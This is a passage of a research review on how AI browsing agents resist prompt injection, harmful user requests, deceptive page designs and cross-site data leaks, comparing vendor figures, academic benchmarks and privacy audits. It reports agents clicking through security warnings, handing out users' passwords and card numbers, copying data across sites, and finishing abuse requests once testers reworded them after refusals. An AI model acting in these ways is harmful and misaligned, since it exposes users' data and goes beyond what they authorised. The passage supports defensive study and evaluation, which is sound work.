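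The pilot also separately tested four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see. New safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%, but 11.2% of the attacks in the main test still worked. Willison (2025) called this "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection could be a good idea.

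The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much a result depends on the attacks used. In November 2025, the safeguards appeared to stop more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the red-teamers' attacks, they stopped only about 5%. Anthropic also turned on extended thinking and changed its grading between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact. But the new grading counts fewer failed attacks as successes, so it can't explain why the attack success rate went up. A more likely explanation is that the safeguards had learned to recognize the older attacks and missed many of the new ones.

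The newer safeguards did much better. With both the probes and the classifier running, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. These rates count only attacks that reached the model. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks or attempts, so readers can't tell how precise the zeros are.

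No attack in the test from the pilot succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when they ran in Claude Cowork, a different harness, even without the probes and classifiers. Anthropic then retired the test because it could no longer measure improvement.

Other published figures come from tests with different conditions. An Anthropic support article gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in Claude in Chrome, measured with combinations of attack techniques already known to work. The Decoder reported a rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result. Real attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so even that limit may be too low.

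### OpenAI's results

OpenAI uses an AI system called GPT-Red to attack its models, including with indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the model had already been trained against this kind of attacker.

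Attacks from outside the company were more successful. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks covered computer use, coding and the use of other software. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder gives rates for Claude models on a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts: 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are lower than Astra's, but the companies may have used different selections of attacks. The results also cover more than browsing, so they don't show which company's browser agent is safer.

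ChatGPT users don't necessarily get the model that scored best. Paid plans such as Plus and Pro got GPT-6 Sol, while the free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report from October 2026. Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%. If the tests were the same, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and about 20 times as often against Luna.

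OpenAI also tested whether its models cause harm in workplace applications when instructions are ambiguous or permissions are complicated. Each task had a safe solution, but OpenAI designed the tasks to elicit mistakes such as buying something without permission or sending private data to the wrong place. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when to stop for approval.

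| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference for the older model, especially for transactions. Without the policy, Astra made far fewer mistakes than the older model, and adding it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't mean that one in 23 ordinary purchases will be unauthorized. But the results show that the written instructions alone don't guarantee that an agent will ask before it spends money.

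OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so the September results no longer describe the company's newest models. Anthropic has also released models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that are newer than those in its browser tests.

### One attempt or many

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The chance is about 10% with 10 attempts and more than 99% with 500. A company that reports 1% for single attempts and one that reports 63% for 100 attempts could therefore be describing equally secure agents.

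Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent was using a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, about eight would give an attacker a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, but the measured success rate reached 78.6% only after 200 attempts. The attacker probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others.

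An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that an agent has a 1% chance of obeying each attack, or that it always obeys in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. In the second case, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds the weak scenario can succeed every time.

In the graphical interface test, an attacker given 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards, down from 78.6% without them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without safeguards, so a rate measured on one kind of task can't be applied to another. The graphical interface was not Claude in Chrome, so these rates don't apply to the consumer extension.

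Repeated attempts can succeed more often than this calculation predicts, because an attacker may learn from each failure. Defenders can learn too, as OpenAI did when it updated Operator's classifier within a day. A website or company might also block an attacker after a few suspicious attempts.

The attempts can be spread across many people. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile review and the attack succeeds 0.3% of the time, about 30 of them will follow its instructions. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if all the agents use the same model and do similar tasks, the attack might work on hundreds of them or on none.

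### WebTrap Park and the effect of the harness

Companies usually test their own harness, so their tests don't show how much of the protection comes from the harness and how much from the model. *WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 combinations of harness and model. Its platform has 1,226 tasks covering harmful user requests, prompt injection and deceptive page designs, which may lead an agent to download a harmful file or give away personal data.

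The test pages record what the agent clicks and types, so the researchers can test an agent without changing its code. They also don't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did, which matters because an agent might write that a request looks suspicious and carry it out anyway.

WebTrap Park gives each combination of model and harness a security score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate averaged over the three kinds of risk. With GPT-4o as the model, the score ranged from 61.67% in the Skyvern harness to 77.41% in Agent-E, so the average attack success rate was 38.3% in Skyvern and 22.6% in Agent-E.

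The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. In Skyvern, Claude Sonnet 4 was more secure than GPT-4o, scoring 72.29% to GPT-4o's 61.67%. In Agent-E, GPT-4o scored higher, with 77.41% to Claude's 70.09%. Within the BrowserUse harness, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.08% when it could see screenshots and 65.01% with text alone.

WebTrap Park's score can make an incompetent agent look secure. An agent that fails to open a form can't type the user's card number into it, so the attack counts as a failure. SeeAct, the simple research harness that did poorly on ordinary tasks in 2025, had the second-best score among the harnesses tested with GPT-4o.

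### Separating resistance from failure

The same research group later dealt with this problem by pairing every attack with a harmless task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, used 505 attacks. If an agent doesn't carry out the harmful action, the researchers check whether it can complete the harmless version. For example, the counterpart of an attack that aims to trigger a harmful download is a page without the attack where the user asks for the download. An agent that fails both tasks may simply be unable to use the page, so the attack is left out of the calculation:

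attack success rate = successful attacks / (all attacks − attacks where the agent failed both tasks)

Suppose an agent falls for 20 of 100 attacks and resists the other 80, but can't do the harmless task in 30 of those 80 cases. Excluding those 30 cases makes the attack success rate 20/70, or about 29%, instead of 20%.

The researchers tested six open-source harnesses with seven models each, and attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time overall. The table compares GPT-4o's results in both studies.

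| Harness with GPT-4o | WebTrap Park | *Harness Matters* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent-E | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| SeeAct | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| BrowserUse, text only | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Skyvern | 38.3% | 38.1% (version 1.0), 57.1% (version 2.0) |

SeeAct dropped from just behind Agent-E to well behind it, as expected if much of its earlier security came from failing at tasks. But the studies used different attacks, so the correction may not explain the whole change. Agent-E did well in both studies, which is better evidence that its design helps.

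The average share of attacks resisted ranged from 57.69% to 79.76% across harnesses, averaged over all the models, and from 58.27% to 77.10% across models, averaged over all the harnesses. The choice of harness therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most secure model on average, but in Agent-E it resisted a smaller share than GPT-4o did.

To check that chance or a few unusual tasks didn't explain these differences, Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. For the probability *p* that an agent resists an attack, the model can be written as

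log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + harness + model + harness × model + attack type + task

The task term accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. The "harness × model" term captures cases where a model does unusually well or badly in a particular harness. The effects of the harness, the model and their combination were all far too large to be due to chance. This held even when the researchers relabeled the excluded cases in the most extreme ways.

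A more capable harness wasn't always more secure. Skyvern 2.0 could handle 85.25% of the tasks, the highest share, but resisted only 58.01% of attacks, compared with 78.20% for version 1.0. Prompt injection attacks succeeded 39.79% of the time against version 2.0, up from 8.04% against version 1.0.

### Which parts of the harness helped

The researchers also changed parts of the harnesses and tested them on samples of 100 attacks, using GPT-4o each time. Agent-E divides the work between several models. One model plans the next steps from a summary written by another, and that summary can include an attacker's instructions. When the planning model also received the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage rose from 19.35% to 43.59%.

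Removing Skyvern 1.0's instruction to keep checking the user's goal had the opposite effect, reducing the share from 70.73% to 54.05%. Letting Agent-E see every element on the page, instead of only the relevant ones, had a smaller effect, lowering the share of attacks stopped at the page-reading stage from 56.94% to 50.70%.

These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons of whole products, which differ in many ways at once. But each sample was small, and results for GPT-4o may not apply to newer models. Buyers also can't see whether a browsing agent's planning model receives the original request.

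In what Wu and colleagues call "naive" attacks, a page offers an unsafe action, such as entering a credit card number in a form for choosing courses, but contains no text urging the agent to take it. When BrowserUse worked from text, it took the unsafe action in 41.27% of the naive versions of deceptive pages and 36.30% of the other versions. This may be because the wording of an attack sometimes alerts the model, while an unnecessary field looks like part of the task.

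In one run, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application and refused to enter a credit card number because it identified the risk. It failed to detect that it had submitted the form successfully, so it kept starting again, which gave the attacker repeated attempts with only one page. On later attempts, the agent treated the credit card field as irrelevant, then as necessary, and finally entered the number, although its instructions not to give out sensitive information had not changed.

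### How commercial agents compared

Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use using the models that came with them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The overall attack success rates were 16.85% for Claude and 15.14% for Gemini, lower than for any of the open-source harnesses.

| Kind of attack | Claude Computer Use | Gemini Computer Use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful request from the user | 9.59% | 1.45% |
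| Prompt injection | 16.67% | 14.29% |
| Deceptive page design | 22.12% | 25.51% |

The results for Gemini are the closest outside evidence here on Google's consumer agent, auto browse in Chrome, but the tests didn't include Chrome's own safeguards. The results for Claude don't contradict the near-zero rates for Claude in Chrome, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and Anthropic measured the extension with larger, newer models and additional safeguards.

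Both agents had the most trouble with deceptive pages. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions in web content may still fill in an unnecessary field or accept a harmful default. Companies that report only prompt injection rates therefore leave out a common way hostile pages succeed.

*Harness Matters* used fixed attacks and had one completed run per attack for each agent, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Three repeats of the whole test with two of the models gave similar results, with an average standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. The tests ran on controlled copies of websites, so the rates don't estimate how often users encounter attacks on live sites.

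### Harmful requests from the user

A user can also misuse an agent, for example to harass someone or break into an account. The agent then has to refuse its own user, whereas resisting prompt injection means following the user's instructions instead of an attacker's. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. In *Harness Matters*, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out only 3.25% of users' harmful requests, but 36.03% of prompt injections against it succeeded. The rates for Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, were 57.94% and 27.78%.

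*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 250 harmful and 250 harmless tasks across four simulated sites. The harmful tasks involved misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. An agent using GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, and one using Qwen-2-VL completed 27.3%. These rates reflect both willingness and ability, because an agent that accepts a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. Both models are now old. Anthropic reports that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

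A trial of commercial agents found much higher rates. For hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), testers tried 20 kinds of abuse, such as resetting someone else's password, testing lists of card numbers and opening multiple accounts. After excluding cases that didn't apply, they counted how many requests each agent completed:

| Agent | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
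| Claude Computer Use | 18 of 18 |
| Manus | 18 of 18 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14 of 16 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 16 of 19 |
| Comet | 15 of 18 |

Together, the agents completed 81 of 89 requests (91%). When an agent refused, the testers rephrased the request or used a simple workaround. They did this in 15 cases, so at least 66 requests succeeded as first written. Only two refusals held, both by Comet. According to hCaptcha, agents that failed usually did so because they lacked a feature, not because they recognized the abuse.

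hCaptcha sells software that detects bots, and its report ends by promoting that software as protection against browser agents. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the agents are dangerous. Its table is also hard to interpret. It lists all 18 of Claude's cases as completed, but also lists three in which a missing feature prevented completion.

The trial had no harmless requests for comparison, and some of the harmful ones resemble things people do legitimately, such as helping a relative reset a password with their permission or trying several coupon codes. An agent that refused every such request would be less useful to honest users. Requests to test lists of card numbers are harder to defend, and it is worrying that agents accepted so many kinds of abuse, even if the exact total is uncertain. The results are from October 2025, however, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas.

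### Whether more layers can solve the problem

Companies mostly respond to these attacks by adding layers of defense. Microsoft, for example, combines stricter instructions for the model, techniques that set untrusted text apart, and tools that detect attacks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Combining layers of protection can greatly reduce successful attacks if the layers fail independently. If the model follows 4% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of those, only 0.4% get through. But if the filter and the model miss the same attacks, nearly all of the 4% can get through. The result for Opus 4.5 was close to this, since the November 2025 safeguards caught few of the attacks that had already succeeded against the model. The newer safeguards caught every attack in the test that had succeeded against Opus 5 alone, which suggests that layers can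 work well when at least one detects the attack.

Critics argue that prompt injection is a structural weakness, because the user's request and the web page reach the model as the same kind of input. Training makes the model better at telling them apart, but an attacker can look for a case it gets wrong. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Wu and colleagues call for more explicit safeguards because they consider it brittle to rely on prompts and the model's own judgment.

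The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about what they mean for users. Attack success rates have fallen steeply, and users of current agents are almost certainly safer from known attacks than users were in August 2025. But PYMNTS describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk, and an attacker who finds the few attacks that work can choose to use those.

The harm also depends on what the agent can access and do. Keeping it signed out of accounts, or restricting its actions with ordinary software as INTACT does, can limit the damage even when an attack on the model succeeds.

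Such limits must themselves be secure. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that four attacks on AI agents published within about ten days in July 2026 share one underlying flaw. In one of them, found by Manifold Security, any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome accepted a command without checking that a real click by the user had triggered it. The attack didn't need to deceive the model with a hostile web page, so a perfect score on a prompt injection test would not have ruled it out. Manifold rated the problem critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read their data without asking for their approval.

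## Audits of privacy and browser protections in finished products

Researchers audit the finished product, including its browser, default settings and the data it keeps between tasks, to find flaws outside the model, like the one Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. For example, Chrome warns people before they open a known phishing site, but an agent built on the same browser code may not. A success rate is unlikely to reveal that difference, and companies' documents may not either. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which reviews privacy policies and help pages, records the controls companies describe but not whether they work.

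UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* reported in 2025 that even browser assistants that only summarize pages and answer questions can threaten users' privacy. Browsing agents raise further questions because they also make choices for the user, such as whether to accept a site's cookies.

### How the broadest audit worked

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examined eight agents using 15 measurements in five areas and found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in every product. ChatGPT agent, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Google's Project Mariner were products for individual users. The other four (Nova Act, BrowserUse, Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director) were mostly tools for developers.

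| Area | Example of a question | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---:|
| Parts of the product | Is the browser up to date? | 8 |
| Dangerous websites | Does a phishing page trigger a warning? | 8 |
| Tracking | Can a tracker recognize the user on different sites? | 3 |
| Privacy choices | Does the agent accept all cookies? | 5 |
| Personal data | Does the agent give it to a website? | 6 |

The researchers meant to count only risks that a person using the agent's underlying browser directly would not face. For agents built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, they used Chrome for comparison. Letting ordinary advertisements through therefore did not count as a vulnerability, because Chrome does the same.

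The total of 30 vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger, because seven of them consist only of a product sending web pages to a model on a company's servers, which is how most consumer agents work. Excluding those seven, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Project Mariner have one vulnerability each, and Director has six.

To see how agents make decisions, the researchers built a small online shoe shop. Its main page linked to two product pages on other domains. The sneaker page was always ordinary, while the dress shoe page contained whatever the researchers were testing, such as a cookie banner. They told each agent to open the main page and find the cheapest shoes. Because the user never mentioned the linked pages, the agent had no reason to assume the user trusted them.

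To test how agents handled personal data, the researchers invented a user named Sarah, with an email address, a password, a zip code in Madison, Wisconsin, and a liking for sushi. Depending on the product, the agent could find her details in an earlier chat message, a connected Gmail account, a personalization setting or the browser's saved addresses. One version of a dress shoe page showed the price but offered a discount in return for her details. Another hid the price until the agent entered her details. The unusual zip code helped the researchers tell real disclosures from made-up values.

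### Missing warnings and an outdated browser

The researchers tested phishing protection by having each agent open a harmless page that Google lists as dangerous for this purpose. Six of the eight agents showed no warning. Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use showed one because they kept the warnings of the browsers they ran in.

Ukani and colleagues describe how a missing browser warning could harm someone. An agent sorting email follows a link to a fake bank and asks the user to sign in, and the user assumes the agent has checked the site. But the test shows only that the browser's usual warning was missing. An agent might still recognize a fake bank by itself, and companies can add other checks, such as the one OpenAI's cloud browser now makes before a sign-in.

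In September 2025, Director was running Chromium 16 major versions out of date. That version has 340 publicly listed security flaws, so a malicious page might have been able to attack the browser without deceiving the model.

Browser warnings also help only if the agent heeds them. BrowserUse's browser warned about a site that had issued its own security certificate instead of getting one from a recognized authority, but the Claude Sonnet model operating the browser clicked through the warning to finish the task. Claude for Chrome refused to visit the same site, and Project Mariner asked the user what to do.

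Some protections worked well. When a site was available over an encrypted connection, seven agents switched to that connection and ChatGPT agent refused to open the unencrypted version. Comet blocked more trackers than Chrome, using an open-source library from Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser.

### Cookies and personal data

The cookie banner had buttons to accept or reject all cookies, so protecting the user took no extra effort. Four agents still accepted all cookies in at least one of three versions of the page. ChatGPT agent and Claude Computer Use did so only when they had to choose before they could see the page's contents. Nova Act did so in that version and when the banner covered the page. BrowserUse always accepted when it ran in Chromium, because it came with an extension that removes cookie banners by agreeing to them. Comet blocked the banner, and Project Mariner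 asked the user.

Disclosing Sarah's details is more serious. Director and Claude Computer Use disclosed some of them even when the page already showed the price. The details these two agents gave the shop included her password, age, race and sexual orientation. Director also submitted her credit card number, but an alert stopped Claude Computer Use from doing so. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and zip code, and only when it needed them to see the price.

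In all three cases, the details came from an earlier message. In products without a saved memory, that message could come just before the shopping request in the same conversation, so the agent might have treated it as information for the task. None of the agents gave away details from a saved address or personalization setting.

ChatGPT agent worked out the user's zip code from the internet connection and submitted it. The study's summary lists this as a disclosure the task didn't need, but in the detailed results, the disclosure happened on the page that hid the price. The other four agents disclosed nothing about Sarah, and mostly entered placeholder values or reported that they couldn't see the price.

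Three of the four authors, Haddadi, Shamsabadi and Snyder, work at Brave, whose browser competes with several of the products they tested. The audit left out Brave's own assistant because the assistant could not yet operate websites. Many of the measurements use public test pages, so other researchers can check them.

### Why an agent can weaken the same-origin policy

An agent's ability to use several websites creates some privacy risks, even if its browser is up to date and shows every warning. Browsers use the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, to prevent code on one website from reading or changing another website's data. A malicious page open in one tab therefore can't read the balance of a bank account open in another.

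The rule relies on a page's origin, which has three parts:

origin = (scheme, host name, port number)

A web page's origin has three parts: the scheme, which shows whether the connection is encrypted; the host name, which identifies the website; and the port number, which identifies a channel on its server. When code on one page requests data from another, the browser allows access only if all three parts match. The same rule applies to a frame, an area of a page that displays content from elsewhere, such as an advertisement. Websites with different origins can still share data if they explicitly agree to.

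The policy doesn't stop a person from copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another. An agent can do the same automatically, because it reads both pages into the model's context and can then type what it has read into either one. The browser treats this as the user's own typing, so the policy doesn't block it.

A malicious page that gets the agent to follow its instructions may obtain data from other websites that the browser stops the page's own code from reading. The protection between websites then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection. Google acknowledges that a compromised agent with unrestricted access to websites could in effect bypass this protection, and it designed Chrome to limit which sites the agent can access during a task to reduce this risk.

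### Which products could read and act across sites

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. Their test pages named animals that a fictional person, Alice, likes. For example, the main page mentioned cats and a frame from another site mentioned horses, so an agent that listed horses must have read the frame. If an agent didn't show the behavior they were testing for, they tried at least three times in new conversations.

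| Product | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when asked | Read a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after switching to agent mode | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
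| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet can each read another site's content and enter it into a page, so they meet the basic conditions for an attack. An attacker would still have to get past the model's defenses.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft only on Atlas. In one version, a page obtained text from a frame belonging to another site. In the other, the frame obtained text from the page around it. The second version is more concerning because sensitive sites usually don't let other sites display private data in a frame, but they may themselves contain frames with advertisements. The demonstration used invented data and simplified instructions, so it showed that the theft was possible but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

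Claude for Chrome, Comet and auto browse refused to follow simple instructions on a test page, but this is only weak evidence of safety because the researchers didn't try to develop more sophisticated attacks. They also tested Claude for Chrome in its "Act without asking" mode, which removes confirmations that might stop an attack. They were especially concerned about Claude for Chrome because it can run its own code inside any page.

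An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on earlier conversations and pages. Such mixing could cause harm even without a prompt injection. If an agent remembers a false phone number from a fake version of a bank's website, it might later give that number to a user who asks how to call the bank.

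The safest designs limited what the agent could read and do. In Firefox, the user clicked a button to send a page's main text to a chatbot, which received nothing from the frames and couldn't act on the page. That may be enough for someone who wants help understanding an article, but the chatbot can't book a table. Edge's agent couldn't type into pages in this test either, but Consumer Reports had earlier used Edge to book a restaurant, so the result probably depends on the mode.

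Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose several ways to combine safety with more useful features. A browser could run a separate agent for each website, record where every piece of information came from and limit its movement between sites. It could also accept certain sensitive actions only from a person. They recommend that people avoid these products until such designs exist. Their April 2026 advice for users is slightly milder. It recommends caution and describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

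Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products. However, the test pages are public and the tests are simple to repeat.

### How often data crossed between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often such attacks work. In each test, an agent handled private data on one imitation page, such as a pharmacy's, and then opened another that contained hostile text. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the attacker wanted. The researchers operated Atlas and Comet by hand, three times for each of 50 combinations of page types.

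Adding up their results gives attack success rates of 66% for Atlas with GPT-5.5 (99 of 150 runs), 61% for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 67% for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates depended heavily on the type of page. Atlas disclosed the data in 29 of 30 runs on imitations of Google Forms, but in 12 of 30 on imitations of GitHub, a site for software projects. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 result is weak evidence of how Anthropic's own extension would perform, because the extension has different safeguards from Comet.

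Without the hostile text, the researchers saw no data move between separate pages. But in another test, the page contained a frame from a different site, and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page in a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, copied the framed data into the box every time. A user could reasonably expect the summary to cover the frame, but probably wouldn't expect the surrounding site to receive the data.

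Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different site. SOPGuard stopped every violation in their test and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. However, many tasks involve moving data between sites, such as copying an address from an email into a shop's delivery form, so SOPGuard may ask the user even when there is no danger.

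*SPIDES* (2026), which presents a competing safeguard, found that SOPGuard both asked for approval unnecessarily and missed leaks. In one harmless task, SOPGuard asked for approval 33 times over 25 runs. In another scenario, a hostile message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never asked for approval because the address and the profile were on the same site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

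### Oversharing with shops

An agent can also reveal too much while shopping on a legitimate website. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) studied this oversharing in *SPILLage*, defining it as disclosing facts about the user that the task doesn't require. They wrote 180 shopping requests for Amazon and eBay that mixed relevant and irrelevant details. In one, a person with diabetes needs affordable glucose test strips, and the accompanying text mentions a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on products for divorce parties.

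The researchers ran the requests 1,080 times in total, using two open-source harnesses, BrowserUse and AutoGen, with three OpenAI models. Oversharing occurred with every combination of harness and model. On Amazon, BrowserUse with GPT-4o directly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and similar actions, and 182 times through typed text. A safeguard that checked only typed text would have missed most of these disclosures. On eBay, the same combination revealed more through text (58 times) than through actions (28 times).

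These counts probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers labeled some of the user's stated wishes as irrelevant, including a wish for test strips that connect to an iPhone by Bluetooth, so an agent could be counted as oversharing for searching for something the user had mentioned wanting. Roh and colleagues compared the models' searches and found that all three filtered out health information effectively but included lifestyle preferences. In addition, the automatic judge was GPT-4o mini, and in AgentRewardBench, experts rarely agreed with a judge based on that model when it reported side effects.

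Removing the irrelevant details before a run raised the success rate by up to 17.9 percentage points, a gain seen with BrowserUse on Amazon when requests included a chat history. In the other settings, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 10.7. Some of the improvement may have come from the agent having fewer wishes to satisfy, and in BrowserUse the agent reported its own success. Still, users lose little by leaving their personal background out of a request. Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information may not be enough. In a small trial with 13 fictional users, that instruction increased the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%.

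Roh and colleagues also tried ten requests by hand on three consumer products. Brave's agent and Atlas revealed no irrelevant information, but Comet repeatedly pasted large parts of the user's text into websites. In one case, it put an entire forwarded email about childhood abuse, including the person's full name, medication and employer, into the search box of a therapist directory.

Comet disclosed none of Sarah's details in the audit by Ukani and colleagues. It may have handled the email differently because the email was part of the request, while Sarah's information was stored elsewhere or came from an earlier message. A product that protects stored data well can therefore still fail to protect what the user has just typed.

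*SPILLage* has two authors who work at Brave, and Roh did the research as an intern there. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* presents the findings and invites readers to test an early version of the company's own agent.

### What companies have fixed

Ukani and colleagues reported 13 problems to the products' makers. The table shows the status they published, last updated on December 2, 2025.

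| Company | Problem reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No phishing warning in Comet | Fixed |
| Google | No phishing warning in Project Mariner | Investigating, at the second-highest priority |
| Amazon | No phishing warning in Nova Act | Paid a reward and was still investigating |
| OpenAI | No phishing warning in ChatGPT agent | Dismissed |
| Anthropic | Personal data leaks in two products, and a model that clicked through a security warning | Asked for more information |
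| Browserbase | Four problems in Director, including its old browser | Dismissed |
| Browser Use | Two kinds of missing warning | No reply |

Browserbase had dismissed the report but updated Director's browser by mid-November, so at least two of the 13 problems were fixed by early December. The later audits by Roesner and Kohlbrenner and by Wang and colleagues didn't repeat these tests, so they don't show whether the other companies made fixes too.

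Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That objection was reasonable because the demonstration used simplified instructions, but attacks by Wang and colleagues later succeeded in about two-thirds of their runs on Atlas. Anthropic did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but the University of Washington later said the company had declined the report. Accounts of Firefox's response conflict. None of the published responses includes a fix for the cross-site risks.

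Audits like these can go out of date within months, or even during testing. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner began, Gemini in Chrome could not type into a page. Google then introduced auto browse, so they had to change the result. They presented their findings on April 26, 2026, less than four months before the planned shutdown of Atlas, the only product on which they had demonstrated the theft. None of these audits covers the cloud browser or the Chrome extension that replaced Atlas and ChatGPT agent.

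## Reviews of documentation, hands-on trials and records of use

Privacy and security audits cover only a few products, because researchers have to set up and repeat every test. A review of companies' documents can cover dozens, but it can't show whether a safeguard works as described. Records of real use and reporters' trials are closer to a customer's experience, though the records rarely include the outcome and a reporter tries only a few tasks.

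### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, such as who makes it, how a user can stop it and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. The researchers read documentation, websites, papers and company policies and explored some products through accounts and demos, but they didn't test how the agents behave.

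The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). In the eight fields on safety and evaluation, 135 of 240 entries were empty (56%). For the five browser agents, 24 of the 40 entries in these fields were empty (60%), compared with 44% for chat agents and 66% for business agents.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a report on how the developer tested the agent and not just the model behind it. They were ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The researchers found documented testing by outsiders for three agents, published scores on tests of ability for nine, and no internal safety results for 25. In a summary of the study, the University of Cambridge called safety disclosure "dangerously lagging".

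The 60% figure is of little use for judging the browsing agents on sale in December 2026. The AI Agent Index website lists the five browser agents as Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon and two Chinese products, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. The index classifies ChatGPT agent as a chat agent, so its system card doesn't improve the browser figure. Claude in Chrome has no entry of its own, and Google launched auto browse four weeks after the cutoff date.

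The Index also shows that agents can be hard for websites to recognize. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that websites could check. Six used strings like Chrome's, and only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

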